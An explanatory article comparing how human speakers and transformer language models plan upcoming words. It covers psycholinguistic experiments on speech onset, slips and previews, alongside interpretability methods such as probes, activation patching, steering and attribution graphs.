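# Planning ahead in language models and in human speakers

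## What it means to plan ahead while producing language

Planning ahead in language production means preparing some of what comes later before finishing the current word. Psychologists have studied it in speakers for more than half a century, mostly through slips of the tongue, hesitations and the time people take to begin a sentence. More recently, researchers have studied it in language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and write by making such predictions repeatedly. People and models both produce language one small unit at a time, yet the early words of their sentences usually fit the later ones.

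A person can start a sentence without knowing how it will end. The German writer Heinrich von Kleist based an essay on this idea in the early nineteenth century. In Pastelegram's English version, *On the Gradual Construction of Thoughts While Speaking*, he supposes that many great orators began to speak without knowing what they would say. In a passage that Sea Urchin quotes, he recommends the practice because a mind that has begun boldly is "obliged to find an end for this beginning".

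*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a rhyming couplet and given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The second line had to make sense and end on a rhyme. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The finished line does not show whether "rabbit" was in any sense present inside the model when it produced "His".

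Researchers use "planning scope" or "planning horizon" to mean how far beyond the current word a speaker or a model has already prepared something at a stated level, such as meaning, words or sounds. The definition has to include the level because Kleist's orator may not yet know how the thought will end but still have the next two words ready, including their sounds.

### From intention to sound

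The standard account of speaking goes back to the psychologist Merrill Garrett, who developed it from speech errors in the 1970s, and the psycholinguist Willem Levelt, who gave it its classic form in *Speaking* (1989). A speaker begins with an intention and selects what to express to achieve it. The result is the message, which has content but no words yet. Grammatical encoding then turns the message into an ordered string of words by retrieving what Levelt calls lemmas, entries that hold a word's meaning and grammar but not its sounds. The lemma for "give", for example, requires a giver, a thing and a recipient, which sets up the frame for "John gave Mary the book". Phonological encoding assembles the sounds, syllables and stresses of the chosen words, and articulation moves the muscles to say them.

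Bock and Levelt (1994) divide the grammatical part further into a functional level, where words receive roles such as subject and object, and a positional level, where they receive their places in the word order. Ferreira (2019) credits this division to Garrett, among others.

Slips of the tongue are the main reason for treating the stages as separate. Levelt analyses one by a student who meant to tell an academic that he did not know a play, *Othello*, well enough. The student said "way" instead of "play" and then corrected himself. The message had nothing to do with ways, and Levelt explains "way" as a blend of the sounds of "well" and "play". On this account, the error arose while the student was assembling sounds, after he had chosen both words, so "well" was already available before he said "play".

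The stages also have to overlap in time. According to Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer (1999), in *A theory of lexical access in speech production*, people prepare two or three words a second in fluent conversation. That leaves 330 to 500 milliseconds for each word, while someone who sees a clear picture can begin to name it within about 600 milliseconds. The comparison is rough because recognising the picture takes up part of the 600, but speakers still have little time to finish preparing one word before starting on the next.

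Levelt proposes that speakers produce utterances incrementally, starting to talk before the whole utterance is ready and preparing the rest while speaking. If a speaker had to complete the message, then the whole grammatical structure, then all the sounds, long silences would separate the sentences. In Levelt's account, each stage instead starts on whatever fragment the previous stage has delivered. To say "John played in Amsterdam last week", the speaker first conceives the event, then conceives the place while grammatically encoding the event. While saying "John played", the speaker encodes the place and conceives the time.

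This only works if each stage can process a fragment without seeing much of what follows, and Levelt gives cases where it cannot. An English speaker stresses "sixteen" on its second syllable, but in "sixteen dollars" the stress moves to "six". To say the first word correctly, the speaker must already have the stress pattern of the second. Word order can also force a speaker to wait. If the thoughts arrive in the order time, place, event, the speaker has to hold the place back until after the event, because English does not allow "last week in Amsterdam John played". Levelt therefore adds temporary stores between the stages, with working memory for pieces of the message and separate buffers for grammatical structure and for sounds.

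Speakers can work on several stages of an utterance in parallel only if most of those stages are automatic. Forming a message takes attention, which covers only a few things at once, but Levelt takes grammatical encoding, phonological encoding and articulation to be largely automatic. If every stage needed attention, speaking would be like playing chess, with long silences between moves. Because so much of the process is automatic, speakers can observe little of their own planning. In *Accessing words in speech production* (1992), Levelt argues that people cannot trace how they retrieve a word and that introspection is nearly useless here. When speakers report that they did not know how a sentence would end, they are reporting only on the part of the message they attended to.

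### How a transformer writes

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token enters as a long list of numbers, and each layer in a stack adds something to those numbers. Lindsey and colleagues describe two components of these layers: multi-layer perceptrons, which transform the numbers at a single token position, and attention, which moves information between positions. Attention compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from every earlier position, then brings in a mixture of what those positions hold, weighted by how well each key matches. The numbers at a given layer and position are the model's hidden activations.

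One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it ends in a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws one token from this distribution, or simply takes the likeliest, and adds it to the input. *Tyler* (2026), a paper on reasoning inside hidden activations, gives the cycle in two formulas:

$$a_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = [x_t;\ \mathrm{emb}(a_t)]$$

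Here $x_t$ is the sequence so far, $\theta$ is the trained parameters, $a_t$ is the sampled token, and $\mathrm{emb}(a_t)$ is the list of numbers that represents that token. The model then begins its next pass.

A language model can use earlier computation as it produces text, even though its formulas pass only the text from one step to the next. As *Information between tokens* explains, a position never receives information from tokens to its right, so the activations at the fifth token depend only on the first five tokens and are the same on every later pass. Software usually stores the keys and the associated contents ("values") from each layer instead of recomputing them, and every new position can draw on all of them. The earlier activations are fully determined by the earlier text, but they can contain intermediate results that the text does not show. If the computation at the end of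 a poem's first line has produced candidate rhymes, those candidates are available at each word of the second line.

An experiment in *Latent Introspection* (2026) depends on this persistence. The researchers added a vector to a model's activations, a technique known as steering, while the model processed the first turn of a conversation. They removed the vector before asking about the injection in the second turn, so it could affect the answer only through the activations stored from the first turn, but it still shifted the model's output.

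A model can thus reread its earlier internal states, but it cannot revise them. If activations at the line break represent "rabbit" and the line then goes in another direction, those activations stay the same, though later positions can give them less weight or compute a different candidate. A speaker has more freedom than a model before speaking, but about as much afterward. Levelt quotes someone who began to call a line vertical and then corrected it: "is a v-, a horizontal line". The speaker probably caught the mistake by inspecting the word internally, but had already said the "v" and could only add a correction, like a model that has produced a wrong token.

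### Forward and backward planning

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call a model's planning explicit when the plan is part of the output and implicit when it exists only in hidden activations. Other researchers call implicit planning "latent". A chain of thought, the working that many models write out before an answer, is explicit planning if it lays out what will follow.

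Implicit planning is harder to establish. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for it in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. For example, a good model continues the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant".

- Forward planning: some internal representation of "accountant" exists early and causes the model to produce "accountant" later. Formally, after an input of $n$ tokens, the representation causes the planned token to appear at position $n + k$ with $k > 1$, so the very next token does not count.
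- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to produce a context in which "accountant" fits. Here it has to be part of the reason why the model writes "an" and not "a".

Forward planning can occur without backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it has processed "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the word in between, "is", would be the same for any capital. Hanna and Ameisen count this as backward planning only if the "Austin" representation helped to cause "is".

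The causal requirement excludes a weaker kind of evidence. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier, to predict a later word from an earlier activation, and sometimes take its success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the counterexample of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, though the task requires no plan. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists several reasons why possible continuations might be decodable from a hidden state: the state may encode general relations in the task, the model may have worked out the consequences on the spot, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the property itself.

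Maar and colleagues use the same two terms a little more loosely. They define forward planning as creating representations that encode something about a later word, and they require causation only for *successful* planning. The stricter definition, which requires causation for any planning, seems better for claiming that a model plans. Its drawback is that intervening on one representation can miss a plan that the network holds in several places at once.

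The conditions apply to people better than one might expect. Levelt's "sixteen dollars" example meets both at the level of sound, with a scope of one word. The speaker has the stress of "dollars" available before saying "sixteen", and this changes how they pronounce "sixteen".

### What improvising can achieve

A good deal of fluent text needs no plan of this sort. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, contrast planning with improvisation, in which the model generates the line token by token and the rhyme word comes into play only at the last position. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No internal feature met their criteria for planning. Cues about sound and cues about compulsion, from "had to grab", appeared to combine at the final word. ("Crunchy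 habit" is perhaps what one would expect from a rhyme found at the last moment, though the wording alone proves nothing.)

Improvisation gets this far because the model has the whole preceding text available at every step, and because most openings leave many endings possible. Probability theory supplies a subtler reason. The correct probability of "an" after a given text $x$ is a sum over all the words $w$ that might follow it:

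$$P(\text{an} \mid x) = \sum_w P(\text{an},\, w \mid x)$$

A network can learn the left-hand side directly, as a regularity such as "descriptions of this sort are often followed by *an*", without representing any particular $w$. The texts it learns from come largely from people who had a noun in mind when they wrote *a* or *an*, and in training the model always continues the true text (teacher forcing). The writers' planning affects the statistics of early words, and a good predictor learns those statistics.

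Fluent human speech is ambiguous in the same way, because the speaker may have prepared the whole sentence or had each word ready just in time. Preparing words just in time causes problems only where an early word rules out good later ones, as "a" rules out "accountant". Much of the evidence about both people and language models therefore comes from articles, agreement, verbs and rhymes.

### Differences between a speaker and a model

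In Levelt's account, a speaker starts with an intention and forms a message before finding the words for it. A transformer's design has no separate stage for forming a message. Training may produce something that plays a similar role, but experiments are needed to find out, and the stages in Levelt's account cannot be assumed to correspond to a network's layers.

Speakers also plan under time pressure. Levelt cites Geoffrey Beattie's finding that about a third of speaker changes in two-person conversations leave a gap shorter than 200 milliseconds. Naming even a simple picture takes several times as long, so people must often begin preparing while the other person is still talking. A speaker who needs more time can pause, but risks losing the turn.

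A standard transformer is limited in how much computation it can do per token, because it applies the same number of layers however easy or hard the choice. Maar and colleagues cite an argument from Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues that a system with constant time per token cannot be reasoning in a principled way on its own. They accept that the argument applies to implicit planning, but respond that a simpler, heuristic kind of planning is still possible and is enough for rhythm and rhyme. The limit is also less strict than it seems, because activations from earlier positions remain available and work can accumulate along the text. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) mentions ways around the limit, such as "pause tokens", which give a model extra computation much as "um" gives a speaker time, and networks that repeat a block of layers a variable number of times.

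Memory may have the most influence on the form a plan takes. A speaker's working memory keeps only a few concepts or bits of inner speech active, so preparing many words early and holding them takes effort. A transformer can attend to every earlier token in its input. When it writes a rhyming couplet, it can look back at the first line's rhyme word with no extra computation, so it has less need to store a plan. In *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), all but one of the open models tested relied on the first line's rhyme word throughout the second line, even where a probe could read rhyme information at the line break.

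## How planning ahead is measured in speakers and in models

Psychologists usually can't tell from a finished sentence how much of it the speaker prepared in advance, so they measure things like how long people take to start speaking, where they look and which mistakes they make. Researchers who study language models can read and change any number inside the network, but they still have to work out which numbers, if any, amount to a plan.

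### Experiments with pictures

Most laboratory methods use pictures, because a picture lets the experimenter control what people say without giving them the sentence. The simplest measure is the time between the picture appearing and the speaker's first sound. Suppose people see a dog, a cup and a third object, and always begin with "The dog". If they start later when the third object has a rare name than when it has a common one, they must have done some work on that name before speaking. If they start equally fast, that work probably came later. Most evidence on the length of the first phrase comes from this measure.

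Experimenters can't tell from a late start alone whether the speaker was finding a word, building the sentence or just taking in a crowded display. To rule out the display, they can ask people to name the same pictures as a plain list. If the delay disappears, it came from building the sentence.

Picture-word interference can distinguish retrieving a word from preparing its sounds. A person names a picture of a cat while ignoring a word printed on it. "Dog" slows the naming, while "cap" speeds it up because it shares sounds with "cat". To study planning, experimenters choose a distractor related to a later word in a sentence, such as "cat" in "The nurse is feeding the cat". If "dog" delays the start of the sentence more than "desk" does, the speaker was already retrieving "cat" before saying "The". Experimenters can use "cap" to test whether the sounds of "cat" were also ready.

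Psychologists disagree about why "dog" slows people down, particularly about whether the two words compete for selection. A related word can also speed people up, for example when the two things belong to the same scene. So a delay is good evidence that the later word was active, but the lack of a delay is weaker evidence that the word was inactive, since the two effects may cancel out.

In a preview experiment, people see one of the pictures, say the cup, for about a second before the full display. This gives them a head start on the word "cup", which helps them start speaking sooner only if they need that word before they begin. The cup's place in the sentence has to vary from trial to trial, because otherwise people may learn that it always comes second and prepare the word earlier than they normally would.

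Researchers use eye tracking to follow planning as it happens. People who name a row of objects tend to look at each one shortly before naming it, so the first look can be used to estimate when they start planning the name. The estimate is rough because people can partly process an object without looking straight at it, and because conspicuous objects attract the eye whatever the speaker plans to say. Researchers also disagree about which part of the eye-tracking record reflects understanding the scene and which reflects finding words.

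### Pauses and slips

Researchers study pauses and slips of the tongue in ordinary talk, where speakers choose what to say. A long pause suggests that the speaker is preparing something, but that could be the next word, the rest of the clause or the point of the whole remark.

Slips of the tongue give more specific evidence of planning. Someone who means to say "put the bread in the oven" might say "put the oven in the bread". "Oven" came out three words early, so the speaker had retrieved it at least three words ahead. This is a minimum, because the speaker may also have prepared words further ahead that came out in order. People who collect slips also miss some and have to infer what the speaker intended. Psychologists later found ways to induce slips in the laboratory, where they control the intended words.

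### A measure for ordinary conversation

Recorded conversations contain far more fluent words than slips. *Back to the Future* (Upadhye and Futrell, 2025) uses the fluent words to measure how much a speaker's upcoming words reveal about the current word.

Let $w_t$ be the word at position $t$, $C_{<t}$ the words before it and $C_{>t}$ the words after it. Earlier studies found that speakers pronounce words with high backward predictability faster. Backward predictability, $p(w_t \mid C_{>t})$, is the probability of a word given only the words after it. It ignores the words before $w_t$, which also affect how likely $w_t$ is. In Upadhye and Futrell's recordings, backward predictability correlated at 0.98 with forward predictability, $p(w_t \mid C_{<t})$, so it is hard to tell their effects apart.

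They replace it with conditional pointwise mutual information (conditional PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w_t;\, C_{>t} \mid C_{<t}) = \log \frac{p(w_t \mid C_{<t},\, C_{>t})}{p(w_t \mid C_{<t})}$$

The numerator is the word's probability given the words before and after it, and the denominator is its probability given only the words before it. The result is positive if the later words make the word more likely, zero if they leave its probability unchanged, and negative if they make it less likely. The sentences below are from Upadhye and Futrell, but the probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic, which uses natural logarithms.

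| Sentence (present word in bold) | Given the past | Given past and future | Ratio | Conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's not against the law to **send** alligators through the mail | 0.01 | 0.40 | 40 | 3.69 |
| I went to the post office to **send** packages through the mail | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.59 |
| She poured the **gin** into her laptop | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

Backward predictability would be high for "send" in the first two sentences, because both end with "through the mail". Conditional PMI is high only in the first, because "post office" already makes "send" likely in the second.

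The measure is symmetric, so it does not show which words influenced which. Suppose "alligators through the mail" has a probability of 0.0001 after "It's not against the law to". By Bayes' rule, its probability after "send" is 0.004, again 40 times as high. The speaker may have planned the ending and chosen "send" to fit it, or saying "send" may have made that ending easier to produce. Upadhye and Futrell accept that their results are compatible with both explanations.

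To estimate the probabilities, they trained a small GPT-2 language model on CANDOR, a collection of recorded video conversations. An ordinary language model predicts each word only from the words before it, so they moved one word of each utterance to the end and marked its original position. The model thus learned to predict that word from the words on both sides. Because they used one model for every probability, random differences between separately trained models could not be mistaken for differences between past and future context.

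Their first study analyzes the durations of 435,795 words from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, excluding utterances in which speakers corrected themselves. It controls for word frequency, predictability from the past, number of syllables, speech rate, and the speaker's age and sex. Words were about 38 milliseconds shorter for each unit of conditional PMI, compared with 24 milliseconds for log frequency and only 2 for log predictability from the past. In a separate analysis by type of word, content words, such as nouns and verbs, were about 34 milliseconds shorter per unit of conditional PMI, and function words, such as "the", were about 4 milliseconds shorter.

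Upadhye and Futrell also tried a simpler measure, the log of backward predictability minus the log of forward predictability, which treats past and future as separate sources of information. It fitted the durations better than conditional PMI did, although adding conditional PMI still improved the fit a little. The cause of the shortening is uncertain. A word that fits what follows may be easier to retrieve, or speakers may say a word quickly when the next ones are ready and stretch it when they need more time.

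The second study covers 773 cases in which a speaker said a wrong word and then replaced it. One speaker said "military", changed it to "government", and went on with "completely roll over and disappear". For each case, the researchers modelled which of 14,116 vocabulary words the speaker would say by mistake. Common words, words made likely by what came before, and words close to the intended one in meaning or sound were more likely to be the error, while words that fitted what the speaker said next were less likely. In the example, conditional PMI was 0.86 for "government" and 0.25 for "military". Conditional PMI predicted the errors better than the simpler measure, which did not improve the predictions once conditional PMI was included.

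Upadhye and Futrell suggest that the preceding words draw speakers towards easy words, and that these errors happen when plans for the coming words constrain the choice too little. I would put less weight on this study than on the first, because the "future" in each case consists of words spoken after the correction. A speaker who has just corrected "military" to "government" will continue in a way that suits "government", whether or not they had planned the continuation when they said "military".

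### Probes, and why decodable does not mean planned

Researchers could compute conditional PMI for text that a language model wrote, but a high value would again show only that the words fit together. With a model, they can also look inside the network for a representation of the later word, usually with a probe.

Suppose a model writes stories that end either at sea or in the mountains. A researcher runs it on 2,000 stories and saves the activations $h$ at one layer, at the tenth word. The probe takes in these numbers, along with the correct ending for each story, and training adjusts its weights $W$ and $b$ until

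$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

gives the correct ending a high probability. The result is a guess for each new story. The researcher compares its accuracy with that of a baseline, such as a guess from the first ten words alone, and can repeat the procedure at every layer and position. Some researchers probe for properties of a whole response in the same way.

Hanna and Ameisen's counterexample, a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6, shows how a probe can succeed where there is no plan. When the model has just written 2, its activations must represent the number 2 in some form. During training, the probe learns that 10 always comes four numbers after 2, so it predicts 10 correctly even though the model only ever adds two to the last number.

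A probe can sometimes predict how a story will end even if the model has not planned the ending. For example, a story that mentions a lighthouse is more likely to end at sea, so a probe can learn to predict that ending from activations that represent only the lighthouse. Hanna and Ameisen also point to earlier work in which probes decoded information that a network contained but did not use. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a network may store a plan in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

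Hanna and Ameisen's causal condition for planning gives a way to check whether a model uses the information a probe reads. In the counting example, a researcher could alter what the probe reads so that the probe predicts 12 instead of 10. If the model still writes 4, 6, 8, 10, its output did not depend on that information.

### Activation patching and steering

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another, using two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The researcher runs the Oakland prompt and saves the activations at one layer and position, then runs the Dallas prompt and overwrites the activations at the same place with the saved ones. If "Sacramento" becomes more likely as the next word and "Austin" less likely, the copied activations carried information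 about the state. Lindsey and colleagues made a narrower swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They suppressed the features for Texas and activated the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". To study planning, a researcher would patch an early position and measure the effect on a word several tokens later.

Steering adds a vector to the activations instead of replacing them. Maar and colleagues build the vector from two groups of prompts, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that call for different later words:

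$$s = m\,(\bar{x}_{C_2} - \bar{x}_{C_1})$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a group's average activation at one layer and one position, and $m$ is a multiplier, set to 1.5. If activations had only two numbers and the averages were (1, 4) for the first group and (3, 0) for the second, subtracting the first average from the second would give (2, −4), and multiplying by 1.5 would give the steering vector (3, −6). Adding it to a new prompt's activations of (1, 5) gives (4, −1), and the model continues from those values.

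Maar and colleagues add the vector at a single token near the end of the prompt, then count how often the later word changes to the one they steered towards. They reason that this could not happen predictably if nothing at the early position affected the later word. They also check whether the words in between change, and for poems they test whether those words still lead to the planned rhyme when the first line is removed. For each model and pair of word groups, they use the layer and position where steering works best. This is reasonable for testing whether planning is possible, but it probably overstates how much the model relies on any one layer and position.

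### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A steering vector may mix several things together, and single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A transcoder deals with this by imitating one of the model's multi-layer perceptrons using more interpretable parts. It takes the perceptron's input $h$, computes a long list of feature activations $z$, and predicts the perceptron's output $\tilde{h}'$:

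$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The $W$ and $b$ terms are learned, and $f$ is a function that leaves most features at zero. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises having many active features. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely. If those texts are all about bookkeeping and the feature makes "accountant" more likely, it may represent "accountant".

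Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, connect such features into attribution graphs. Their version, the cross-layer transcoder, lets a feature read from one layer and contribute to all later ones. They start with one prompt and one output token to explain. They replace the perceptrons with transcoder features, keep the attention patterns from the original run, and add error terms wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is then a product:

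$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. A source with activation 3 and connection 0.5 contributes 1.5, and another with activation 2 and connection −0.25 contributes −0.5. If the target has no other inputs, it receives 1.0 in total. The output is a graph whose nodes are input tokens, features, error terms and possible next words, and whose arrows show these contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, typically keeping a tenth of its nodes and losing a fifth of the behaviour it explains. They also group similar features by hand.

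One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the last three words of the name to features that promote the matching letter. Because the graph describes a substitute model, these paths are only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested it in the original model by setting the features for one word at a time to the negative of their usual value, which weakened the features for the matching letter. In such a graph, a sign of planning would be an arrow from a feature for a later word, active at an early position, to the words in between.

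### How interventions can mislead

The most common worry is that a strong intervention can push activations far outside their normal range, so the model's response may reveal little about how it normally works. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, turned a request for an antonym into one for a synonym, but had to apply the synonym features at six times their natural activation. Strong steering can still be justified, because a transcoder captures only part of what the model represents and setting a feature to zero leaves the rest in place, but it needs controls. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied planning features by five, they did the same to randomly chosen features, and the random features did not improve the model's answers.

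An intervention can also work without any planning. The vector for "accountant" might resemble the vector for "an", so that boosting one directly raises the other. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated their interventions with all other features frozen, which leaves only the direct effect. An intervention at an early position can also alter the very next word, so that the model continues a different sentence, and a later word may change for that reason alone. Researchers keep the words in between fixed to isolate the effect on the later word, and let them vary to test for backward planning.

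Negative results are even harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. They report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute model is also imperfect. The largest one Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on half of their test prompts. And because the method takes attention patterns as given, a graph cannot show why the model attended where it did.

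In these experiments, Lindsey and colleagues hold the changed activations fixed up to a chosen layer. Effects before that layer are guaranteed to agree with the graph, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For this reason, they put most weight on changes in the model's output.

### Pairing the two sets of methods

Distractor words and picture previews are also interventions. The experimenter changes what the speaker sees or hears and measures the effect in milliseconds, whereas steering and patching change a network's internal activations and their effect is measured as a change in probability. A standard transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it has no equivalent of a slow start or a pause. Layers have no known equivalent in a speaker. Distance in the text can be measured in words for both speakers and models, though a model's tokens must first be converted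 to words because it may split one word into several tokens. Conditional PMI also has the same unit, log probability, for spoken and generated text.

| Method with speakers | Closest method with models | Result for speakers | Result for models | Common unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to speech onset | None | Milliseconds before the first sound | Fixed number of layers per token | None |
| Picture-word interference | Steering | Milliseconds of delay or speed-up | Change in the probability of a later word | Words ahead, but not size of effect |
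| Picture preview | Activation patching | Milliseconds saved | Change in output probabilities, by layer and token | Words ahead, but not size of effect |
| Eye tracking | Probes | Time of each look, in milliseconds | Accuracy, by layer and token | None |
| Pauses | None | Milliseconds and place in the sentence | None | None |
| Slips of the tongue | Errors in generated text | Words or sounds by which an item came early | Wrong tokens | Words, after conversion from tokens |
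| Conditional PMI | Conditional PMI of generated text | Log-probability units, related to milliseconds of duration | Log-probability units only | Log-probability units |
| None | Transcoders and attribution graphs | None | Contributions of features to one another | None |

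## How many words speakers prepare before they start talking

Psychologists have defended three answers to the question of how much a speaker must prepare, at a minimum, before starting to talk. A speaker about to say "The dog and the foot move above the kite" might need to prepare only "dog", the phrase "the dog and the foot", or the whole clause, including the verb and "the kite".

### One word, one phrase or one clause

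Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, illustrate the view that speakers prepare only one word before they start talking. Their example is a speaker who wants to express that ten plus seven is seventeen. If the idea of ten becomes active first, the speaker retrieves "ten", puts it at the start of the sentence, assembles its sounds and says it, perhaps before knowing how the sentence will end. The speaker will then probably continue with "and seven make seventeen". This account also explains how people choose between wordings, since the word they retrieve first goes first. In an experiment by Kathryn Bock (1986), people who had just seen the word "worship" tended to start with the church when they described a picture of lightning striking a church.

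In Bock and Levelt's theory, the natural unit of planning is the clause. The verb gives the nouns their roles, so the speaker needs it before the structure can take shape. Slips such as "put the oven in the bread" fit this theory, because the speaker must have had both nouns active at once even though they belong to different phrases. Similarly, Antje Meyer (1996) found that when Dutch speakers described an arrow next to a bag, hearing a distractor word related in meaning to either noun delayed the start of the sentence.

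In another family of theories, the speaker first works out a rough sentence structure from the message and then retrieves words in the order the structure requires. Konopka (2012), in *Planning ahead*, calls this structural incrementality and contrasts it with lexical incrementality, in which the speaker retrieves one word at a time and builds the structure from those words. If structure comes first, how far ahead the speaker plans it can differ from how far ahead they retrieve words. For example, a speaker might have prepared "the something and the something" but found only the first noun.

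### Longer first phrases start later

Smith and Wheeldon (1999) showed people rows of three drawings that moved up or down, and asked them to describe the movements from left to right. Depending on the movements, the correct sentence was like "The dog and the foot move above the kite" or "The dog moves above the foot and the kite". Both sentences name the same three objects in a single clause and start with the same two words. If speakers prepared only "dog" before speaking, or the whole clause, they should have started both equally fast. They started 77 milliseconds later on sentences like the first, which begin with a coordinate phrase (two nouns joined by "and").

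The delay doesn't seem to come from people seeing two objects that move together as a group. That would happen whatever they planned to say, but Randi Martin and colleagues (2010) found no such delay when people named the pictures as a list. The delay also remained when Martin's team varied the verb, so it doesn't depend on always using "move", which makes "dog" plus verb an easy pair to prepare. In 2004 Martin and two colleagues had tested two people with brain damage. The longer phrase caused marked difficulty for the one who had trouble holding word meanings in short-term memory, but not for the one who had trouble holding sounds. The extra work therefore seems to involve meanings and words.

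Speakers also plan some of what comes after the first phrase before they start talking. Smith and Wheeldon found that people started two-clause sentences, such as "The cup moves up and the hat and the chair move down", 142 milliseconds later than one-clause sentences, such as "The cup moves up". This delay probably overstates how much of the second clause they planned, because the two-clause displays contained three objects and the one-clause displays only one or two.

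What counts as the first phrase is less obvious. In "The cup above the hat is blue", the full subject is "the cup above the hat". Yet English speakers in a study by Allum and Wheeldon (2007) began such sentences about 100 milliseconds sooner than sentences like "The cup and the hat are blue". They seem to have prepared only "the cup" before speaking.

Perhaps the speakers had prepared only the main noun, the one the sentence is about. Japanese allows a test of this because a modifier comes before its noun, so "the cup above the hat" is roughly "hat above cup". Allum and Wheeldon had Japanese speakers produce subjects that always contained four nouns, and varied how many of the four were in the opening modifier. Each noun moved into the modifier delayed the start of speech by about 50 milliseconds. The speakers were preparing the first phrase, even though it only modified the main noun.

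### What a preview reveals

Those delays could still come from building the structure rather than finding the words. To separate the two, Allum and Wheeldon's *Scope of Lexical Access in Spoken Sentence Production* (2009) gave people a preview of one of the two objects. Filler trials with other sentence types kept the structure unpredictable. In a preliminary experiment, people started roughly 200 milliseconds sooner whether the preview was a picture or a printed word. This suggests that seeing the picture activates the word as well as the idea.

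The table shows how many milliseconds a preview of each noun saved, with the nouns listed in the order speakers said them.

| Sentence | Preview of first noun | Preview of second noun |
|---|---|---|
| English, "The duck and the spanner are green" | 120 | 60 |
| English, "The dog above the table is green" | 88 | −4 (no effect) |
| Japanese, "The dog and the vase are red", as a set | 122 | 48 |
| Japanese, "The dog and the vase are red", as a loose list | 72 | −30 (not reliable) |
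| Japanese, "The vase above the dog is red" (spoken order: dog, vase) | 176 | 8 (no effect) |

A preview of the second noun helped only where "and" joined the two nouns. In the last row, the sentence is about the vase, but seeing the dog early helped and seeing the vase early did not. Allum and Wheeldon take this as evidence that speakers apply Japanese word order before they retrieve the words. A theory in which the most prominent idea supplies the first word has trouble explaining this result, because the dog is only there to identify the vase.

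The two Japanese versions of "and" serve as a control. *To ... wa* treats the dog and the vase as a set, often in contrast to other things, while *mo ... mo* is closer to "the dog is red and so is the vase". The displays were identical, so if people had retrieved both names merely because the pictures shared a colour, the vase preview should have helped in both versions, but it helped only with *to ... wa*. This result also conflicts with the researchers' earlier proposal that the planning unit is the "functional phrase", the smallest unit with a single role in the message, because both nouns have the same role in the *mo ... mo* version too. They now think that how tightly the nouns are bound also matters, and they leave open whether meaning or grammar binds them.

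Even in a tight phrase, the second preview saved only about half as much time. This may be because speakers need the sounds of the first noun before they start but only the meaning and grammar of the second. Alternatively, a very active second word may interfere with the first.

### Evidence for one noun at a time

Griffin (2001) asked people to produce sentences such as "The clock and the television are above the needle", and varied how hard each object was to name. A schooner is hard to name, for example, because people may call it a ship, a boat or a sailboat. Only the difficulty of naming the first object affected when people started speaking. Eye-tracking studies of such descriptions similarly find that how long people look at an object depends on its own name and not on the name of the next object.

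Zhao and Yang (2016), in *Lexical Planning in Sentence Production Is Highly Incremental*, looked for the same limit in brain recordings. They used the fact that people name pictures more slowly when all the pictures in a series belong to one category, such as fruit, probably because similar words are harder to choose between. Chinese speakers described pairs of objects, such as a chair and a boat. Some sentences joined the two nouns with "and", and others used the second noun only to locate the first, as in "the chair above the boat". People started later and their brains' electrical response changed when the first nouns in a series shared a category, but not when the second nouns did, even in the sentences with "and".

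This conflicts with the preview results, and repeated structures may be part of the reason. Griffin's speakers used one structure throughout. Zhao and Yang used one structure in each series and repeated the same six pictures. They argue that this repetition should have encouraged people to plan further ahead, which would make their result stronger. Konopka argues nearly the reverse about studies with a fixed structure, saying that once the structure is routine, people can name the objects one by one, much as in a list. Konopka's explanation fits the contrast with Smith and Wheeldon, who mixed their structures, but neither study tested it directly.

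Speakers may also plan a sentence's structure further ahead than its words. In *Lexical availability and grammatical encoding scope during spoken sentence production*, Wheeldon, Ohlson and colleagues had people describe four moving pictures with sentences such as "The dog and the hat move above the fork and the tree". On half the trials, people saw one of the pictures beforehand. When they could not predict where the previewed object would come in the sentence, seeing the hat early helped only if "hat" belonged to the first phrase. In a phrase with three nouns, a preview of the last one did not help, yet people still started later than with two nouns. They seem to have planned a place for the third noun before retrieving the word itself.

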